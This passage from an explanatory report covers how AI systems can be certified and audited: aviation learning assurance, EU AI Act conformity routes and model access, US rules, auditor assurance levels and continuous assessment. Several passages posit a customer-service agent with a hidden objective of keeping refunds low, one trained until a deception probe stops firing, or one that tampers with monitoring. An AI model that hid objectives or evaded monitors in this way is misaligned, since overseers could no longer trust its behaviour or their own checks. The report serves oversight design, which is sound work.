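The label here is the one the network gives the new input. A high value means the input lies far from familiar examples, relative to the gap between categories, so a tester might check it first. But Weiss and Tonella (2022) studied 32,200 trained networks and confirmed an earlier finding that a simple measure of the network's uncertainty about its answer picks out the inputs a network gets wrong better than neuron coverage or surprise does. That measure needs only the output probabilities. A certifier cannot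 use any of these methods to determine when a network has been tested enough.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has focused mainly on the data and the training process. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, introduces "learning assurance", meaning planned steps to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements and work on new data and under difficult conditions.

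Aircraft engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, working down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's version is W-shaped because the developer verifies the model once after training and again after turning it into aircraft software. For a camera system that recognises runways, the main steps would be:

1. Write the requirements and define the conditions in which the system will work, such as ranges of light, fog and camera blur. EASA calls these conditions the operational design domain.
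2. Collect and label images that represent those conditions, and keep separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Set the acceptable performance and the training method, then train the model.
4. Test the trained model on the test images, including rare cases, images from outside the domain and images designed to mislead it.
5. Convert the model into software for the aircraft, and check that the conversion has not harmed its behaviour.
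6. Test the converted model again and integrate it with the aircraft's hardware and sensors.
7. Confirm that the data and tests covered the whole domain, and that the complete component meets its requirements.

EASA warns that the old test set may no longer be valid if the model fails the test in step 4 and the developer corrects the model. The developer may then need a new, independent test set, for the same reason that a language model's developer should not train on the official prompts.

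Step 7 replaces coverage of the code with coverage of the operating conditions. EASA expects the performance tests to cover every pair of parameters. If the runway system has five parameters, each divided into four ranges, there are 160 pairs of ranges to cover, compared with 1,024 combinations of all five. Testing pairs is a practical compromise, but it covers only the parameters someone thought to list. If the model also reacted to a particular advertisement beside the runway, the tests could cover all 160 pairs without revealing that reaction.

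EASA also asks the developer for a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on its training data. One formula that it gives is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the patterns that this type of model can fit, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With a million examples, a d of 10,000 and a risk of 5%, the limit is about 23 percentage points, which is far too loose to be useful. A modern network usually has a much larger d. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

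It therefore also accepts limits that are calculated from a large, separate test set and do not depend on the model's complexity. With a million independent test images, a standard formula gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 0.12 percentage points above the measured rate. The most useful guarantee available thus comes from behavioural testing and applies only to conditions like those in the test.

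### What aviation asks about the inside of a model

EASA comes closer to asking for internal evidence than the general AI standards do. It asks developers to identify what engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need explained about a model, and to document methods that meet those needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour.

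EASA's examples for image networks include pictures of what a network's filters detect, inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and maps of the parts of an image that influenced an answer. EASA calls these examples illustrative and sets no pass mark. A developer could presumably satisfy the wording with attractive images that would not reveal a hidden trigger. EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to "open the 'AI black box'" far enough and may then need other measures to reduce the remaining risk.

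EASA compensates by limiting where developers can use machine learning. Under the 2024 guidance, it will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in components below levels A and B. The guidance limits unsupervised learning, which uses no labelled examples, to level D and excludes models that continue to learn in service. These limits keep trained models out of the levels where DO-178C requires the most thorough structural coverage, because EASA does not yet have acceptable ways to meet its hardest objectives there.

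SAE International, a standards body for engineers, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are writing a joint standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only supervised models that do not change in use, and in aircraft it is limited to level C or below. For some air traffic systems, the draft allows one level higher than EASA's 2024 guidance does.

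According to the presentation, the basic difficulty is that engineers can trace ordinary source code to functional requirements but cannot directly trace the detailed design that a machine develops during training.

All three projects were unfinished in autumn 2026:

| Project | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | A proposed third edition appeared in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate without a human present |
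| EASA's rules | A first proposal, published in November 2025, responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Still a draft in late October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. The earlier target was June |

The dates for the guidance come from EASA's announcement (2026) and its paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities (2026). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports the plan for the second proposal, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives the new target for the joint standard. The first SAE ballot on that standard drew about 1,800 comments.

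Even a finished framework may leave developers to work out much of the method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for a neural network and trace one to the other.

### Functional safety

Functional safety concerns equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as the control that stops a factory robot when someone walks into its path. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, divides AI technology for such equipment into three classes. Developers can use existing safety standards for Class I. Those standards do not fully cover Class II, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary properties. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known.

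The report also considers how the equipment uses AI, because a program that controls the emergency stop needs much stronger evidence than one that suggests when to oil the robot. A small set of decision rules that engineers can read might fall into Class I, while a large language model controlling the emergency stop would probably fall into Class III. A developer could avoid much of the difficulty by using AI to plan the robot's movements and a simple conventional circuit to control the emergency stop.

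Nobody can certify a product against TR 5469, because it is a technical report and contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, but it was still in draft in 2025. Carmakers have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024.

### Medicine without a known mechanism

Drug regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works. In the United States, the manufacturer must show through well-controlled studies that the drug is effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. If nobody knows the mechanism, a prescription drug's label must say so. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works.

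Medicine has good reason to judge treatments by their results rather than by how they are thought to work. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were linked to sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, so the treatment seemed sensible. But in a trial of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (Echt and colleagues, 1991). The evidence about the mechanism had been misleading, and only a trial that counted deaths could show this.

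An AI certifier could draw the same lesson about a probe. If the telephone company trained its agent until the probe no longer detected a "deception" signal in its activations, customers might still lose refunds they were owed, so counting the refunds would be better evidence than the probe's result.

The comparison with drug approval supports behavioural testing for claims about rates and benefits, but it is less helpful for claims about hidden objectives. A pill does not recognise a trial and behave differently in it. Every batch also contains the same molecule, which regulators check by closely inspecting the chemistry and the factory. Regulators do not certify that a drug lacks hidden properties when they approve it. They accept known side effects and the possibility of rare unknown ones, which a trial of a few thousand people can easily miss. A certifier following this model could state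 that customers recover overcharges at least as often with the agent as without it, but not that the agent has no hidden objective.

### How much carries over to a trained model

Aircraft software has traceability in both directions. An engineer can start from a requirement and find the code that fulfils it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement behind it. Certifiers work back from the code to find functions that nobody asked for. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that this does not work for modern AI because developers do not build a large model to a full specification of its behaviour, and they discover many of its abilities only after training.

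| What makes internal evidence useful | Aircraft software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | Yes | Yes, if training stops and nobody changes the weights |
| A record of how it was made | Requirements, design and reviews | Data, training settings and test results |
| A path from each requirement to the parts that fulfil it | In the design documents | Researchers can find some parts by experiment |
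| A reason for every part | Yes, or the developer must justify or remove it | No |
| A way to spot parts the tests never used | Structural coverage | No reliable equivalent |

A certifier can keep much of the first two rows. Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*, notes that the US aviation authority treats a model with fixed weights as "machine-learned" software, which gives the same output for the same input. The developer can also record where each training example came from and who labelled it. EASA asks for this traceability and for checks that the software on the aircraft still matches the trained model. Such records would help an assessor discover that the telephone company had rewarded its agent for low refund totals, but would not show what the agent learned from the reward.

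Activation patching partly restores the link between a requirement and the model, because it can show that one part of the agent contributes to its refusals. But researchers assign that part its purpose afterwards, and it may have other functions that nobody has looked for. The experiment may also leave some refusals unexplained, whereas a developer of level A aircraft software must explain every line of code that the tests did not reach.

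Nobody can yet trace each part of a large network back to the reason it is there. EASA asks developers who reuse a bought-in model to analyse its unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. The language model behind the telephone company's agent can probably write poems and translate recipes, and the weights it uses for those tasks also help it answer billing questions. A filter could block poems, but the company could not cleanly remove the ability to write them, the way an engineer might delete a subroutine. An assessor also could not list the model's functions and confirm that none of them was a plan to keep refunds low.

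The older methods still work on the parts of a product that people designed. The telephone company could put an ordinary program between the agent and the customer database, and have it release a record only if the caller is logged in and the account belongs to that caller. This is another decision with two conditions, and three tests would give it the coverage that DO-178C requires at level A. A reviewer could read the program and look for any other route to the data. Inspecting that program would probably give a certifier more assurance about the disclosure claim than inspecting the model would, although the program would not stop a fraudster who had stolen a customer's password.

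## Who may look inside, who audits, and how long a certificate lasts

An assessor can read the telephone company's access program or probe its language model only if the company agrees or a law compels the company to allow it. European law gives the European Commission the strongest right to look inside a model, which the Commission would use to investigate a developer rather than to certify a product. American law relies mainly on what developers publish about themselves. Everywhere else, access depends on the contract between developer and auditor.

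### When a European provider may assess itself

The AI Act's conformity assessments apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a plain-language guide, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers. There are three main routes:

- For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring and credit, the provider checks its own system. Compliance Kit's *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)*, a guide for companies, calls this internal conformity assessment.
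- For biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- For products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in that law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it.

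If the telephone company built a model to screen job applicants, it could therefore declare the model compliant without showing it to an outside certifier. If it built software that judged callers' emotions from their voices, it would need a notified body to assess the software unless suitable standards were available. EN 18286 covers only quality management, so on its own it would not let the company avoid the outside assessment.

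The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies a similar rule to products. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid using an outside assessor, called a notified body, by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the AI system. Adding AI does not otherwise force the manufacturer to use a notified body. Delays in the standards committees could therefore send more products to notified bodies.

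The Omnibus also includes measures to prevent a shortage of assessors. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, if their existing approval covered certain requirements for independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission becomes responsible for assessing systems before sale if they need a third-party assessment and its AI Office supervises them. This office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

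Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to a legal update on Mondaq, the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in products to 2 August 2028. Systems in service before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore put a hiring model into use in November 2027 and avoid the new duties until it made such a change. This exemption may also discourage useful repairs.

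### When a notified body may see the parameters

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what happens when a notified body assesses a system. The body proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for the AI system.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, limited to what it needs for the assessment.
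3. It may ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests of its own.
4. It may ask for the trained model and its relevant parameters, which include the weights, but only if this is necessary to assess conformity, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons for the request.
5. It issues a certificate, with any conditions, or refuses one and explains why.

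The fourth step makes internal evidence a last resort. This order protects trade secrets and works for claims about rates, which a notified body can usually settle with better tests. It works poorly for hidden objectives, because a model with one may pass every test and give the assessor no particular reason to ask for more evidence. The assessor would also have to tie the request to one of the Act's requirements, such as accuracy or robustness, and none of them generally prohibits hidden objectives.

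Access to data comes earlier and may be more useful in practice. If the telephone company had trained its hiring model on a biased manager's decisions, the notified body could find this in the training data without interpreting the model's weights. When a system fails the assessment because of its training data, Annex VII requires the provider to retrain it before applying again.

The same assessor rights apply when a notified body examines AI in a regulated product. The notified body can later visit the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, carry out periodic audits, and repeat tests on systems it has certified. But when a provider assesses itself, no notified body is involved at any stage.

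### The Commission's power to inspect general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and be built into many products, like the language model inside the customer-service agent. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate such a model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

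Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026.

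Evaluators need permission to modify the system's state because activation patching, unlike probing, changes it. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Without those logs, it is harder for the provider to learn the test questions and train a later model on them.

The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand the weights merely because they might be interesting. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers, available since 2 August 2026, held in reserve. Those powers include fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover and orders to restrict or withdraw a model.

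An evaluation under Article 92 does not produce a certificate. If the Commission inspected the model behind the telephone company's agent and closed the case, the company could not cite the closure as proof that the model had no hidden objective. The Commission might have examined a different risk or found too little evidence to act.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, which providers can voluntarily use to demonstrate compliance, covers more routine evaluations. Under its safety chapter, from July 2025, providers of the most capable models should give evaluators access suited to the test, which can include activations, raw output scores and versions with few safeguards. They should also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The code sets no pass mark for what evaluators find through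 internal access. The European Commission has consulted experts on what qualifications and independence these evaluators should have.

### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, so a developer could comply by reporting that none did. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the report more legal weight than a marketing claim, but in ISO's terms it is still a first-party declaration.

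Two other Californian bills, described here in their 2025 forms, concern certifiers and auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers or their models. An early version offered certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits, which would give them a reason to seek certification but would also make a weak certifier dangerous. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report misconduct by them, but it would not set the tests they perform.

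Unlike SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. What such an auditor can examine matters to a certifier, because a law can require a company to hire an auditor without giving that auditor the right to inspect the weights. An auditor can complete an annual review of procedures using only documents and interviews.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not legally enforceable. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These are measures to review procedures.

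| Rule | Tests of behaviour | Review of procedures | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, self-assessment | By the provider | By the provider | None for an outside certifier |
| AI Act, notified body | Reviews the provider's tests and can run its own | Yes | Parameters, as a last resort |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission can run them | Through requests for information | Can include weights and changes to the running system |
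| EU code of practice | Yes, often with external evaluators | Yes | When the test calls for it |
| California's SB 53 | The developer assesses risks and publishes a summary | The developer publishes its framework | No right for outsiders |
| California's SB 813 (2025 form) | Left largely to the certifying body | Left largely to the certifying body | Left largely to the certifying body |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 form) | None | Covers the auditors, not the AI developer | None |
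| Illinois' SB 315 | Depends on the scope of the audit | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audit |
| White House accord | No agreed test | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No agreed right |

### Embedded evaluators

Some developers have offered more access than the law requires. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

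These September statements were promises of access, not audit results. An evaluator inside the company could watch staff make decisions and ask about unreleased models. This would help with one weakness of ordinary certification, which is that the developer chooses what to submit. But such access is of limited use if the company can decide which meetings the evaluator attends, end the arrangement after a critical finding, or veto publication. Before relying on an embedded evaluator's work, a certifier would need to see the terms on all three points.

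### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. Each level adds to the access provided by the level below. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor might conclude | What the audit could still miss |
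|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, with output probabilities, written reasoning and filters that can be switched off; a few internal documents | A three-week test found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, full safety cases, incident records and staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
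| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, and detailed records of computing use | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware and unannounced visits | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

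When the paper appeared in January 2026, auditors had already carried out early AAL-1 pilots. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at that time, but thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research. They therefore have an interest in more auditing, but they also know from their work what current audits leave out.

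The higher levels mainly protect against a dishonest company. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, at AAL-2 the auditor checks a sample, and by AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat. A dishonest model is a separate problem, because the telephone company's supplier could open every file and weight in good faith and the auditor might still miss an objective that the supplier knew nothing about. Brundage and colleagues include interpretability research among the methods for AAL-3, but they also list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at that level. An AAL-3 certificate would therefore justify more confidence that the developer had hidden nothing than that the model had hidden nothing.

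The paper also explains why an audit of one model can mislead, even if every finding is correct. It calls these mistakes "abstraction errors" and describes four:

- The auditor examines the company's best-behaved product and overlooks a riskier one. The telephone company might submit its public agent and not the internal version that staff use, which can open every account.
- The system changes after the audit, for example when an engineer relaxes a filter.
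- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model that never reveals an address may still pass one to a second program that does.
- The public product is secure but the systems behind it are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the whole company. That makes sense for catastrophic risks, which may come from a model the company never releases. For a certificate about customer data, a company-wide audit would be expensive and mostly irrelevant. A product certificate with a carefully written scope would be more useful to the customer.

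### Auditor independence and payment

In most audits, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Annex VII likewise lets the provider apply to a notified body of its choice. The provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body, which makes it harder to approach several bodies and keep the most favourable answer. Developers who hire a laboratory privately face no such restriction.

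A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to pass a product, since the auditor earns the same whether it passes or fails, but the auditor may still hope to win next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues note that accounting rules elsewhere treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor specialising in frontier AI would find these limits hard to meet because there are few frontier developers. Even if every client paid the same fee, the auditor would need at least 7 clients to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%.

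Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company, require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They allow some flexibility because so many experts have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. For example, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical task under a lead auditor but could not lead the audit.

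At AAL-3, someone other than the company under audit would have to pay the auditor. A regulator could collect a levy from all developers and assign the auditors, or an insurer could pay for the audit before it offered cover. Either arrangement would make the auditor's next contract depend less on a favourable report. A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this can work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central pool and subject to repeat checks. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

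The Commission applies its own test of independence to the experts it appoints under Article 92, considering shared ownership, management and staff, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if it has serious doubts about the expert's independence. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which keeps the pool larger but allows disputes over who is independent.

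Even a fully independent auditor can do poor work, so Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. This new body would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. For interpretability evidence, it could give every auditor the same set of models with planted faults and publish how many faults each auditor found.

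### What ends a certificate's validity

Article 44 of the AI Act limits a notified body's certificate to four years for the uses listed in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment. For a language model, a change to the system will usually make the evidence out of date long before the certificate expires.

| Change | Example at the telephone company | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
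|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | The supplier replaces the model with an improved version | Needs a full repeat | Probes need retraining or at least retesting, and patching experiments need repeating |
| New tools | The agent gains the ability to change a customer's address | Needs new tests of the tool and of how it combines with the others | A probe still runs, but its error rates on the new conversations are unknown |
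| New uses | The company offers the agent to hospitals for booking appointments | Says little about the new callers and requests | The same, unless the claim concerned the model alone |
| New instructions or filters | An engineer tells the agent to be more helpful to callers who have forgotten their password | Needs a repeat for the affected claims | The weights are unchanged, but the activations may differ |

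Under Annex VII, a provider with a certificate must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and described in advance from a new assessment. A provider can only report a change if it recognises that the change matters. This is difficult with a language model because a small edit to the instructions can change seemingly unrelated behaviour.

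The auditor also needs a way to detect unreported changes. At AAL-2, auditors would develop a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with that of the model in use. They might send both models the same few hundred prompts and check whether the pattern of answers differed more than chance would explain. This could reveal that the supplier had replaced the model, although a change that affected only rare conversations might barely alter the signature.

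Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which the certificate lists the conditions it depends on and loses its status automatically when one of them no longer holds. Checks would be more frequent for things that change faster, with a review of the company's management once or twice a year, an extra review after each release or serious incident, and continuous automatic monitoring of the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how much an AI system must change before it needs a new certificate.

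The more often an agent is retested, the more likely it is to fail by chance, even if it is well within the limit. Suppose the supplier updates the model every month, and the agent's true disclosure rate stays at 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit. The agent has a 74% chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 clean conversations, but only about a 3% chance of passing it twelve times in a row. If the certifier uses a test of 4,740 conversations and allows one disclosure, the chance of passing all twelve tests rises to about 36%. Allowing three disclosures in about 7,750 conversations raises it to about 91%, while an agent exactly at the limit still has only a 5% chance of passing each test. A standard that requires a new test after every update therefore needs larger tests that allow a few disclosures, or many good products will lose their certificates.

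### Continuous conformity assessment

The European telecommunications standards body ETSI has published a procedure for systems that keep changing, called continuous auditing based conformity assessment, or CABCA. The specification, ETSI TS 104 008, works in repeated cycles. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes the process, which for the telephone company might go as follows:

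1. Scoping. The company collects the requirements that apply to the agent, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies, in a single conformity specification.
2. Operationalisation. It turns each requirement into something a program can measure. "Protect customers' privacy" becomes a risk (disclosure to the wrong caller), a metric (disclosures per 1,000 conversations) and a threshold (fewer than 1).
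3. Trigger. A cycle starts on a fixed date or after an event, such as a model update, a change in the kind of calls or an unusual result.
4. Evidence. Software gathers logs, test results, samples of data and the model's parameters.
5. Assessment. An automatic engine compares the measurements with the thresholds and updates the agent's conformity status.
6. Report. The new status goes on record with links to the evidence, so that an auditor can see how it has changed over time.
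7. Correction. The company repairs any fault, and the next cycle measures whether the repair worked.

The company can review the results itself or let an outside auditor read them through a secure connection. A certification body can also use the evidence as it arrives to keep a certificate up to date. Each system has a named person responsible for decisions about its risks, so there should be someone to respond to a failed check.

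Outside review at the end of the cycle may come too late, because the company does the scoping and operationalisation itself. If the company counts a disclosure only when the agent reads out a complete address, the engine will report an agent that reveals half an address as conforming. A certifier using CABCA should approve the metrics and thresholds before the first cycle, and approve any later changes.

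The automatic engine also has to allow for chance. With 10,000 conversations a day, the limit of 1 in 1,000 is 10 disclosures. An agent with a true rate of 0.8 in 1,000 meets the limit but would still make more than 10 disclosures on about 18% of days. If its certificate lapsed each time, customers would soon ignore the warnings. An agent at twice the limit would exceed 10 on about 99% of days, so the engine could wait for several days of evidence and still catch it quickly. These figures assume that the monitor recognises every disclosure, which is the hardest part with live conversations.

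CABCA can include a model's parameters as evidence without using interpretability. The simplest use would be a digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes whenever the weights do. The fingerprint could prove that the company was still using the certified version, but would give no information about that version's objectives. A company could also run a linear probe on every conversation and record the scores, though the probe's threshold would need the same evidence about false alarms as the threshold for any other test.

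### Monitoring of medical devices after approval

Medicine shows how easily monitoring after release can be neglected. Konrad and colleagues cite a scoping review, a broad survey of the available evidence, that found a prospective study of performance after release in only 9.0% of documents for approved AI devices. A prospective study follows a plan set in advance, whereas a complaints system depends on somebody noticing a fault and reporting it.

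A hospital that read the documents would usually have found no plan for detecting a decline in accuracy, for example after it bought a new scanner or began to treat older patients. Some manufacturers may have monitored their devices without mentioning a study in the documents, and the figure does not mean that 91% of the devices became unsafe.

Konrad and colleagues propose a revocation requirement under which the organisation would also document how soon it would act once a trigger is reached. The telephone company's rule might require the privacy officer to disconnect the agent from customer accounts within an hour of the monitor confirming a stated number of disclosures. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan. Under the Omnibus, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the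 first of the postponed high-risk rules apply.
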